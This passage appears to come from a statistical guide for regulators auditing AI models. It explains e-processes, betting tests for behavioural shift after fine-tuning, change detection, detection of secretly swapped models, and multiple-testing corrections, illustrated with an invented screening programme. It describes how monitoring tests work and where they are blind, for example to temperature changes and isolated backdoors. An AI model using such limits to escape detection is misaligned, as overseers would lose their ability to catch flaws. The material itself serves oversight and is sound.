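An e-process removes the need for a plan. It is easiest to understand as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the model is flawed. The odds must be fair if the null hypothesis is true, so that the gambler cannot expect to profit from a sound model. If the money grows a great deal anyway, the null hypothesis is probably false.

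Wald's score is a bet of this kind. Each failure triples the money, and each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. A sound model fails 1% of prompts and passes 99%, so the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, which makes the bet fair.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game, and can never go into debt, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α dollars. If a gambler could reach $20 more than 5% of the time, and stopped there, they would end up with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% can therefore check the money after every prompt and escalate when it reaches $20.

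The guarantee covers any reason for stopping that does not depend on future results. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives the example of a researcher who runs out of money to collect new data. It also shows that evidence from separate trials of the same null hypothesis can be multiplied. If a January test ends with $5 and a February test of the same model ends with $6, the auditor has $30 and can escalate, although neither test was enough alone.

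To clear a model, the auditor places a second bet, against the claim that the model fails at least 3% of prompts. To keep the miss rate at or below 10%, the auditor has to turn $1 into $10 on this bet, which takes 113 straight passes, two more than Wald's test requires.

The gambler must place each bet before seeing the result. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports simulations of a fair coin tossed up to 500 times, with a check after every toss. The test rejected the hypothesis that the coin was fair as soon as the evidence reached 20. The false-positive rate was 4.2% when the evidence was calculated using a bias fixed in advance, but 22.5% when it was calculated using whichever bias best fitted the tosses so far, which amounts to betting after seeing the results.

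An auditor who is unsure of the flaw's failure rate can split the gambler's starting dollar among several guesses, such as 2%, 3% and 10%, and add up the winnings. Johari and colleagues used a continuous version of this method in a commercial platform for online experiments. In their simulations, misjudging the spread of guesses by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5%.

An e-process that covers every possible limit at once needs more samples than one built for a single limit. Usama and Qadir calculated how many samples each needs to show that an update stays within a 2% limit when no sample shows an unwanted change. The first needs 451 and the second needs 172, which is close to the theoretical minimum of 149 for any valid sequential method. For an update that changes 1% of decisions, half the limit, the first took a median of 2,340 samples and the second took 1,070.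 A regulator that can choose a limit beforehand should therefore do so.

An e-process can also miss small differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes tests for detecting whether a gateway has secretly swapped one model for another. The e-process needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated one, and it caught both more than 99% of the time. When the only difference was temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, it raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of 200-query runs. An auditor should therefore treat a run with no alarm as inconclusive, not as a pass.

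### A betting test for changed behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) applies the betting method to models that change after an audit. The test compares the current model with the version the regulator approved, and it needs only black-box access.

Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. The gambler is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches how the two models' scores differ, then bets that the next batch will differ in the same way. If the two models behave identically, the network has no real difference to learn and cannot make money on average. If they differ, its bets improve as it sees more data.

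The test also has a tolerance setting, ε, for changes too small to matter. After each prompt, it divides the gambler's money by e^ε. With ε at 0.0038, this cuts the money by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so a difference can trigger an alarm only if betting on it multiplies the money by more than that.

In the strictest experiments, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero. They fine-tuned each of three safety-trained models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) on 50,000 unsafe answers, saving ten versions during training. They tested each version 48 times against its original on prompts known to provoke toxic text, with up to 2,000 samples per test. Even for the Llama3 versions closest to the original, the test raised an alarm almost 80% of the time. Detecting versions further from the original took fewer samples, often only hundreds.

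To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They ran 24 tests per model, each with up to 4,000 samples, and checked the result after every 25. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs (4.2% for Llama3, 0% for Mistral and 0% for Gemma). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, raised four in 72 when repeated at every check (8.3%, 0% and 8.3%). Chance could explain a difference this small, so Ville's proof is a better reason to trust the betting test than these results.

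Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, by measuring the effect of a change they considered harmless. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama3 on five unrelated sets of tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. With ε at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing Llama3's sampling settings, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run. As ε rose towards a version's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell towards zero, as it should. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, though nobody had tried to make it toxic. It moved further from the original than a version tuned to refuse fewer requests.

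In another experiment, the tolerance was the change in translation quality from adding a few examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama3-8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, it found no significant difference in up to 600 samples. Adding examples had improved the larger Llama3 almost to the level of the larger Aya, so the tolerance was wide enough to cover the gap.

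A regulator would have trouble writing such a tolerance into a rule. The distance depends on what the neural network can learn, and Richter and colleagues found that their estimates for heavily fine-tuned models kept growing as they added data. A limit of 0.0038 therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the network and the number of samples.

The test also needs a good scoring program, which does not yet exist for behaviours such as deception. Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test for backdoors or other highly isolated changes.

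### When the auditor chooses each question

An auditor looking for weak spots uses each answer to choose the next question. Zhou and colleagues define two null hypotheses for this kind of audit. The model's null is that no sizeable weak group exists, and the auditor's null is that the search will find one. In their experiments, a group counted only if it made up at least 5% of inputs. A separate e-process tests each null, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/α.

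The gambler in the first e-process bets on wrong answers. Since the auditor may need time to find the weak group, the most successful version starts a new bet at every step so that early losses do not use up all the money. It also learns how large a failure rate to bet on.

Zhou and colleagues first tried this on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated a model's answers by assigning each type of question a probability of being answered correctly. The required score was 85%. In the worst case, the simulated model answered 25% to 40% of chemistry questions correctly, and in milder cases 50% to 75% or 60% to 77%. The auditor could not see the subject labels and could check at most 250 answers. The version that restarted its bets and learned the failure rate found the weakness most often. No version reported a weakness in a model that had none.

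Some audits reached a decision after only 15 to 25 answers, but in those runs the auditor already knew where the weakness was. The weakness can also be very large, as when a model gets 60% to 75% of chemistry questions wrong, four or five times the 15% allowed. A flaw that raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, however, produces only about one failure in every 33 prompts, so 20 answers are too few to detect it reliably.

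The other experiment used real answers from a language model that had extracted information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The auditor learned from the text alone to concentrate on the weak categories, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor picked it was −0.84. The same version of the e-process again did best, apart from an auditor who knew beforehand which categories were weak.

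Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan did worse. In the GPQA experiment, they often rejected the auditor's null hypothesis for models with a real weakness, so those models passed the audit.

A search can find a flaw early but cannot usefully clear a model early. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will find a weak group within m questions. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before question m, no test with a 5% error rate can have more than a 5% chance of passing a model that deserves to pass. For example, two searches of 40 questions might go identically for the first 30, after which one finds a weak group at question 35 and the other never finds one. Any rule that often passes the second model after question 30 will pass the first just as often, because the answers so far are the same.

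Wald's test can clear a model after 111 prompts because every prompt comes from the same pool, so the early ones are a fair sample of the rest. This isn't true of an adaptive audit, which searches for a group where the model is weak. A regulator that uses adaptive audits should therefore set the number of questions beforehand and refuse requests to stop early because the model has done well so far. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking more questions where the risks are high or the weak group may be small, though in their experiments budgets of 10, 40 and 70 questions gave similar results.

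### Detecting when a model changed

All of these tests assume that the model is sound or flawed from the first prompt and stays that way. If a sound model becomes flawed later, a gambler who never restarts will be slow to detect the change. At 500 prompts a month, ten months of betting against a sound model would typically reduce $1 to about 10^−20 dollars. If an update then raised the failure rate to 3%, the gambler would need more than seven months to win back the losses and reach $20.

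Change-detection methods solve this by adding a new gambler with $1 at every prompt, in case the change happens there. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control, tracks the richest gambler's money. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up all the gamblers' money. If the total is M before a prompt, it becomes (M + 1) × the multiplier for that prompt's result, because the new gambler brings $1 and everybody makes the same bet. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both methods to cases where the auditor doesn't know the exact distribution of results before or after the change.

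These methods eventually raise a false alarm on any sound model, so auditors measure the average run length, which is the average number of prompts before that happens. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches A dollars, the average run length is at least A prompts, because each prompt adds only one new dollar and fair bets cannot increase the total on average.

This guarantee is much weaker than Ville's for the same threshold. A single e-process with a threshold of $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a change detector with the same threshold might raise one every 20 prompts. An auditor can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that real changes then often take longer to detect.

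The regulator in the invented programme can tolerate about 15 false alarms a year among 495 sound models, or one per model every 33 years. At 500 prompts a month, 33 years is 198,000 prompts, so a threshold of $198,000 is enough to keep false alarms within that limit. Detecting a model whose failure rate had jumped to 3% would take roughly 900 prompts, or a little under two months. Because the gambler's money grows exponentially, a much higher threshold adds little delay. Accepting four times as many false alarms would shorten detection by only about 100 prompts.

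Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address changes that nobody can describe beforehand. Their betting method keeps updating its hypothesis about what has changed, using only 30 earlier examples as a baseline. In one version, a language model proposes a description of the change in words. In a stream of restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version soon identified what had changed and was only slightly slower than a detector that had been given the change in advance.

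They also tested the method on an AI system that drafts clinical notes at a hospital in San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive detectors flagged the update much sooner than detectors with a fixed measure. But many of the doctors said the update had made the notes better organised and removed unnecessary information, so the alarm did not point to a flaw.

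### Which guarantee suits a model that changes every month

An auditor can't assume that earlier results still apply after an update, even a narrow one. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on medical questions and found that 9.9% of its answers to questions outside medicine changed. Average accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so an auditor who checked only overall scores would have missed the changed answers.

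An auditor can run one e-process through all the updates. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if every version is sound, but the gambler's losses on earlier versions will hide a flaw in a later one. A high total may also reflect a flaw in a version that the developer has already replaced. The auditor should therefore restart the e-process at each announced update.

Restarting brings back the problem of repeated tests. One solution is to divide a single error budget, α, among all future updates. Usama and Qadir give update number t a share of 6α/(π²t²), and these shares never add up to more than α, however many updates there are. They use this to limit wrongly approved updates, but it works equally well for false alarms. With an α of 5%, the first update gets a 3% error rate and the twelfth gets 0.02%. The gambler would need $33 to trigger an audit of the first update and about $4,700 for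 the twelfth.

This is more protection than the regulator needs. It would limit the programme to about 25 false alarms ever, when the regulator can handle 15 a year, and would make flaws in later updates harder to catch. Deep-audit capacity renews each year, so a yearly limit on false alarms fits better. With 495 sound models each updated 12 times a year, there are 5,940 tests a year, so a limit of 15 false alarms allows a rate of 0.25% per test. A fixed test with a threshold of 13 failures in 500 prompts meets this limit, with about 11 false alarms a year.

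An e-process with the same false-alarm rate has to reach $400, which takes 15 failures by the 500th prompt, compared with 13 for the fixed test. The fixed test is the better choice if the regulator controls the test and always runs all 500 prompts. If the auditor might stop early, or ask for more prompts after a borderline result, the e-process is better even though it needs two more failures. A change detector can run alongside either test to catch updates that the developer doesn't announce.

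Each update also needs fresh test prompts if earlier results influenced what the developer released next. Otherwise the developer gradually selects versions that happen to do well on those prompts. Usama and Qadir show that approving every candidate update on reused data requires a much stricter error rate, because the auditor has to allow for every sequence of releases that could have happened.

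Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update is allowed to alter up to 5% of the decisions outside its stated area, 12 updates could alter as many as 60%, and 20 could alter all of them. A test that compares each version only with the previous one could approve every update. The regulator should keep access to the version it originally audited and compare new versions with that one as well.

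## Testing one model on many benchmarks

The examples so far gave each model one test and assumed that any flaw would show on it. In the full programme, each model takes 40 tests, and a flaw shows on only one of them. If each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one false alarm. The threshold of 10 failures is slightly stricter and flags 3.1% of sound models per test. A regulator that escalated every model with 10 or more failures on any one test would still flag 72% of sound models and order about 355 unnecessary deep audits a year.

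In statistics, a family is a set of tests judged together. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in the family.

### Dividing the error rate

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so forty tests with a false-positive rate of 0.125% each produce a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whether or not the tests are independent. A sound model has a 0.19% chance of 13 or more failures and a 0.065% chance of 14 or more, so the threshold must rise from 10 failures to 14 to meet that rate. Sensitivity on the test where the flaw shows then falls from 93% to 64%.

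Because failures come in whole numbers, this trigger flags only 2.6% of sound models, or about 13 a year, which is about half the 5% allowed. It also catches about three of the five flawed models, so the total fits within the budget of 20 audits. A threshold of 13 would catch 74% of flawed models but raise 36 false alarms.

Longer tests can restore the lost sensitivity. With about 900 prompts per test and a threshold of 20, the regulator again catches 93% of flawed models and keeps each test within its 0.125% false-alarm limit. The extra 16,000 prompts per model take few resources compared with a deep audit, provided the auditor can find that many that don't repeat existing ones.

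Correcting for many comparisons also requires more questions on public leaderboards. A table of K models implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual statistical tools handle only two models at a time. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared every pair of five open models on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total, and calculated how many questions each would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. Eleven of the 40 comparisons had too few questions. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by about 2.1, which raises the count from 11 to 14. The multiplier grows slowly. By the same formula, 1,000 comparisons would require about 3.1 times the uncorrected number of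 questions.

Most of the unresolved gaps were already too small to resolve before the correction, including all seven of two points or less. Kotawala also compared models in neighbouring ranks among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Correcting for the nine comparisons did not change which pairs could be resolved, but allowing for similar results on questions within the same subject raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

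Sture Holm's 1979 procedure can flag slightly more tests than comparing all 40 p-values with 5%/40, while keeping the chance of any false flag within the same 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/40. If it falls within that limit, the auditor flags the test and compares the next p-value with 5%/39, then 5%/38, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit.

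The guarantee holds because only the first mistake matters. Suppose 30 of the 40 null hypotheses are true. Before the auditor wrongly flags one of those 30, at most 10 tests have left the list, so the limit is at most 5%/30. The chance that any of the 30 tests has a p-value below 5%/30 is at most 5%.

Holm's procedure escalates the same models as the Bonferroni correction, because its first step is that correction. It may flag more tests for a model, which gives the deep auditors more leads. They should not rank those leads by adjusted p-value, because the procedure never lets an adjusted value fall below that of a smaller raw value, so different raw values can end up tied. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, and three pairs had the same adjusted value of 6.5%.

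### Limiting the share of false alarms

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling a different quantity, the false discovery rate. It is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, with the share counted as zero if there are no alarms. Their procedure also sorts the p-values, but the limit for the k-th smallest of m is k/m times the target rate. The auditor finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

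Here are eight invented p-values with a target of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.63% | 0.71% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.63% | 0.83% | 1.88% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.63% | 1.00% | 2.50% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.63% | 1.25% | 3.13% |
| 6 | 21% | 0.63% | 1.67% | 3.75% |
| 7 | 45% | 0.63% | 2.50% | 4.38% |
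| 8 | 80% | 0.63% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Bonferroni flags one test, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the third p-value, even though it misses its own limit, because the fourth meets its limit. The reasoning is that if all eight null hypotheses were true, about 8 × 2.5% = 0.2 of the p-values would fall below 2.5% by chance. Four did, so the expected share of false positives among them is about 0.2/4, or 5%.

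The choice of correction can change what a study concludes. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether a model's ability to recover a conversation that has gone wrong correlated with its scores on six existing benchmarks, using 16 models. Three of the six correlations remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and none did after Holm.

When the decision is whether to escalate a single model, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% also limits false alarms to at most 5% of sound models. All 40 null hypotheses are true for a sound model, so if any test raises an alarm, the share of false alarms is 100%. The expected share is therefore the probability of raising any alarm, which is also what family-wise control limits for a sound model. In the invented programme, Benjamini–Hochberg escalates every model that Bonferroni does. It also escalates a model with 13 failures on each of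 two tests, or 12 on each of five, and raises the false-alarm rate only from 2.6% to 2.7%. This extra sensitivity helps if real flaws tend to show on several tests, but not if they show on just one.

The two rates differ once a model has some real flaws. Benjamini–Hochberg may add a false finding to every 19 true ones, which does little harm if deep auditors use the list only to decide where to look. It suits subgroup checks for the same reason, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to limit the share of groups that an audit wrongly marks as badly served. If each finding leads to a fine or a public accusation, one false finding does damage no matter how many others are true, so the regulator should control the family-wise rate.

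Regulators should also watch for a weakness in Benjamini–Hochberg, which is that every certain alarm loosens the limit for the remaining tests. If 20 of the 40 tests were so hard that every model failed them, the limit for the next test would be 2.6% instead of 0.125%.

### When benchmarks overlap

Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any dependence between tests, but the correction is less sensitive than it could be when tests tend to fail together. If the 40 tests were 20 tests given twice, the regulator could lower the threshold to 13, catch 74% of flawed models instead of 64%, and keep the family-wise error rate at 3.7%.

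In *ProactBench*, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of established benchmarks remained significant after Holm's correction. These correlations are across models, so they mainly show that a model that scores well on one benchmark scores well on others. For a trigger, it matters whether sound models' false alarms coincide across benchmarks. They will if some sound models fail slightly more often on every benchmark, or if the benchmarks share prompts or an automated judge that makes the same mistakes on all of them.

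Resampling methods measure the overlap instead of assuming the worst. One of them is the Romano–Wolf procedure, a general method for testing many hypotheses at once that Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published in 2005. An auditor who is comparing several models on the same questions can apply it as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of questions from the old one, with repeats allowed, and keep all the models' scores on each question together.
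2. Shift the scores so that no true difference remains, and record the largest difference that chance still produces among all the comparisons.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and use the value that only 5% of those largest differences exceed as the cutoff.
4. Flag every comparison beyond the cutoff, remove those, and recalculate until nothing new appears.

If the comparisons overlap heavily, the largest difference is smaller than it would be among independent ones, and the cutoff falls.

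Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare eleven correction strategies and choose defaults for evalstats, a free package for analysing AI evaluations. With 20 groups and 190 comparisons, Bonferroni and Holm had family-wise error rates of about 2%, below the permitted 5%. Romano–Wolf came closer to 5%, at 2.7% to 3.8% depending on the type of score. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for samples of 30 or more and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones.

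The gain in sensitivity was small, though. On continuous scores, Bonferroni separated the best group from all the others in 39.3% of runs, Holm in 40.5%, Romano–Wolf in 41.5% and Shaffer in 41.6%. Benjamini–Hochberg reached 45.5%, but it does not control the family-wise error rate when some differences are real.

Neither of the recommended methods, Shaffer's procedure and Romano–Wolf, suits a safety trigger well. Shaffer's procedure relies on logical links between comparisons, such as the fact that if models A and B differ, C cannot equal both. Forty tests of one model against a fixed standard have no such links. Arawjo also warns against using Romano–Wolf on pass/fail data when any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. In the invented programme, a sound model has fewer than five failures on 44% of its tests.

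A regulator with many past results can apply the same idea to whole models. It records each earlier model's highest failure count on any of the 40 tests and sets the threshold so that about 5% of sound models reach it. This takes far fewer reference models than correcting the tests one by one. With m reference results, the smallest p-value an auditor can report is 1/(m + 1), so reaching 0.125% on a single test takes at least 799 sound models, more than the programme audits in a year. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a guideline of about 10,000 reference samples for each of 1,000 hypotheses. Using the highest count per model requires only a 5% cutoff, which an auditor can estimate fairly well from 495 sound models. If the tests have different normal failure rates, the auditor must first put the counts on a common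 scale.

### Narrow flaws and broad shifts

Instead of looking for the worst test, an auditor can add up all the results. The table compares the Bonferroni trigger with one that escalates a model for 224 or more failures in all 20,000 prompts:

| Model | Escalated for 14 failures on any test | Escalated for 224 failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.6% | 5% |
| Fails 3% of prompts on one test | 65% | 17% |
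| Fails 1.2% of prompts on every test | 13% | 86% |

The total number of failures hides a narrow flaw (see the first section), but it reveals a slight worsening across all tests. Such a worsening adds 40 failures overall, yet rarely brings any single test to 14.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in models compressed to run faster. It compares the original and compressed models question by question and keeps only the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. If compression did no harm, each model should be right on about half of these. The pooled test adds up these counts across all benchmarks. The max-drop test takes the largest standardised loss on any benchmark and simulates how large that loss would be by chance. A third test, Fisher's method, sums −2 ln p over the benchmarks, so several moderately small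 p-values can together give a significant result.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best at detecting a slight decline on every benchmark, and max-drop was best at detecting a large decline on only one. Fisher's method fell in between. Adding benchmarks that the problem did not affect made a decline on a single benchmark harder to detect.

Real models showed both patterns. One altered version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8 points over 25,282 questions, and the pooled test gave the smallest p-value of the three tests, 0.002%. Another version lost only 0.1 points overall, and its pooled p-value was 21%. But on the science benchmark GPQA, it did worse than the original on 17 of the 21 questions where their results differed, and the max-drop p-value was 1.4%.

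Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. A regulator can get most of the benefit with fewer false alarms by also setting a threshold for total failures and allotting it a small share of the allowed false-alarm rate. A threshold of 234 total failures adds at most about 1% to the false-alarm rate and still catches two-thirds of models with the broad shift. This threshold and the threshold of 14 on any single test would together raise at most 18 false alarms a year.

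### What counts as one family

The 5% limit means little until the regulator says which tests it covers. In the invented programme the options differ enormously:

| Family that shares the 5% | Tests | Threshold | Flaws caught on the affected test | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test alone | 1 | 10 | 93% | 355 |
| One risk category | 10 | 13 | 74% | 36 |
| One model | 40 | 14 | 64% | 13 |
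| One year's models | 20,000 | 19 | 18% | 0.02 |

The family of tests should match the decision, so if the regulator decides model by model whether to escalate, one model's tests belong together. A family that covers the whole year would produce a false alarm only about once in 40 years, although the regulator can handle 15 a year, and it would miss most flawed models. Separate families for risk categories make sense if each category has its own audit team and budget, but a model tested in four categories then has up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

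The shares within a family needn't be equal, because Bonferroni's argument works for any division that adds up to the permitted total. Suppose four of the 40 tests cover help with biological weapons. Using a threshold of 13 for those four tests and 14 for the rest raises the sensitivity of the four from 64% to 74%. It produces about 15 false alarms a year, which is the most the regulator can handle.

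Drug regulators rank outcomes more formally. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) groups a trial's outcomes into families by clinical importance. The primary outcomes determine whether the trial met its objectives. One common method, the fixed sequence, tests the most important outcome at the full 5% significance level and moves to the next only if the first result is significant. A safety trigger should not copy this stopping rule, because if the biological weapons tests came first, a model that passed them would not be checked on any of the others.

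The family of tests also has to be written down before anyone sees the results. Kübler and colleagues tested 17 altered models and corrected across benchmarks, but not across models. They report a drop of 0.3 points in one version of Llama-3.3-70B as significant, with a pooled p-value of 2.5%. The drop is not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 17 models, but it is if the family excludes the four controls, in which only the hardware or software setup had changed. Either family is defensible, so an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results can determine whether the drop counts as significant.

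Leaderboard analysts can also weaken the correction by counting only the comparisons they highlight. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) avoids this by correcting for all 28 pairs of systems, so the number of comparisons does not depend on which systems win. *evalci* also counts comparisons that the analyst made but did not report.

A company running a drug trial wants a positive result, and the FDA's draft guidance, as quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, warned that "the choice of analyses can be influenced by a desire for success". A developer facing an audit trigger wants a negative result, so it benefits from a larger family of tests. Adding 40 irrelevant tests to the invented programme would raise the Bonferroni threshold to 15 and cut sensitivity from 64% to 54%. The regulator should therefore control additions to the list as well as deletions.

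An AI agent that searches for bad behaviour forms new hypotheses as it works, so the number of hypotheses isn't known in advance. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' outputs, such as longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Without statistical control, the methods they tried had false discovery rates between 40% and 100%.

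Madras and colleagues first added a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses the betting evidence described in the previous section. It flags the k strongest of m hypotheses if the k-th gambler has turned $1 into at least m/(k × target rate) dollars. Unlike the original procedure, it works however the hypotheses depend on one another. It brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true ones on average. In the invented programme, with its 5% target, flagging a single test would require its gambler to reach $800, which takes 16 failures and cuts sensitivity to 43%.

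Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by counting only the hypotheses that the agent actually tested. In the standard version, the part that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a rough grade of the evidence, not the model's answers, to stop the agent from adjusting the number of hypotheses to suit the results. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

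### Models that arrive one after another

Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the p-values, so it requires all of them first, but a regulator may have to decide on each model as it arrives. *PAPRIKA* (2020) defines an online version of the problem, in which the analyst must set a rejection threshold for each hypothesis and decide whether to reject it before the next one appears.

Online methods keep a running allowance for error. The allowance starts no larger than the target rate, shrinks with each test, and grows with each alarm. This idea, known as alpha-investing, dates from 2008. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari introduced LOND and LORD, which they described as the first methods to guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate itself. LORD sets the threshold for each test from the timing of past alarms, so the threshold becomes stricter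 after a long period without one.

*SAFFRON* (2018) refines this by estimating how much of the error budget was used on true null hypotheses. A test uses none of the budget if its p-value falls below a preset threshold, such as 0.5, because true null hypotheses produce such values only half the time. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), SAFFRON can make more discoveries than an improved version of LORD when a substantial fraction of the null hypotheses are false and the evidence against them is strong.

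Flaws in the invented programme are too rare for these methods to work well. Even if the trigger caught every flaw, true alarms would come about 100 models apart. Suppose the limits after each alarm shrink in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, like the shares for successive updates in the previous section. The limit for the hundredth model since the last alarm would then be about 0.0003% for its 40 tests together. An alarm would require 21 failures on one test, and only 8% of flawed models fail that often on the test where the flaw shows. LORD can shrink its limits more slowly, but they must still shrink towards zero. A regulator whose audit capacity renews every year does better with the same limit for every model.

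Online control is more useful when automated findings arrive continuously and many of them are real. Successive findings may be related, for instance when a developer releases several models built on the same base. The original proofs for LORD and SAFFRON required independent p-values, and *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to cases where nearby tests tend to err in the same direction. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) adds a computer-checked proof of one online guarantee, but warns that software can break the assumptions behind such guarantees without anyone noticing. A script that reruns failed tests and keeps the better result would break those assumptions.

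## Screening many models when serious flaws are rare

With the threshold raised to 14 failures to allow for 40 tests, the trigger in the invented programme flags about 64% of flawed models and about 2.6% of sound ones. The chance that a flagged model is flawed (the trigger's positive predictive value) also depends on how common flawed models are.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a share π of all models is flawed. The trigger correctly flags a share π × sensitivity of all the models and wrongly flags a share (1 − π) × false-positive rate. The predictive value is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

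predictive value = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds form, which the cost rule for setting a threshold already used:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are π / (1 − π), and the likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.64 / 0.026, or about 25.

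With 5 flawed models in 500, the prior odds that a model is flawed are 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 25 to 99, a 20% chance. In a typical year the regulator sends about 3 flawed models and 13 sound ones to deep audit. If only 1 model in 1,000 is flawed, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and a flag raises them to 25 to 999, a chance of about 2.4%. The regulator still gets 13 false alarms a year, but flags a flawed model only about once every three years.

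For most flagged models to be flawed, the likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against a flaw. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the false-positive rate must be below about 1% in the version with five flawed models. In the 1-in-1,000 version, it must be below 0.1%, which is equivalent to one false alarm every two years.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the matching formula for negative results. About 484 models a year pass, and just under two of them are flawed, so a model's chance of having a flaw is 1% before the test and about 0.4% after it passes.

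The likelihood ratio of 25 is an average over all flagged models. A model that only just reaches 14 failures is much less suspicious than one with 20. Because the flaw could be on any test, a model's likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for its 40 tests. If the other 39 results are ordinary, one bad test gives roughly these figures:

| Failures on the worst test | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw if 1 in 100 models is flawed | If 1 in 1,000 is flawed |
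|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 56 | 36% | 5% |
| 18 | 520 | 84% | 34% |
| 20 | 4,900 | 98% | 83% |

The regulator should therefore audit the models with the most failures first. The percentages depend on the assumption that flawed models fail 3% of prompts on the affected test. If they fail 2%, a model with 20 failures has a 67% chance of being flawed, not 98%.

Screening more models increases the number of false alarms but doesn't change the predictive value. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks a million innocent people against 1,000 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, so an innocent person matches five on average. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15, which gives each innocent person a 0.0226% chance of being flagged and produces about 226 false alerts.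 If the 15 attributes had to be named in advance, the chance of matching them all would be about 1 in 10^35, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. If the population also included ten real targets and the system caught them all, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

### Adding a retest before deep access

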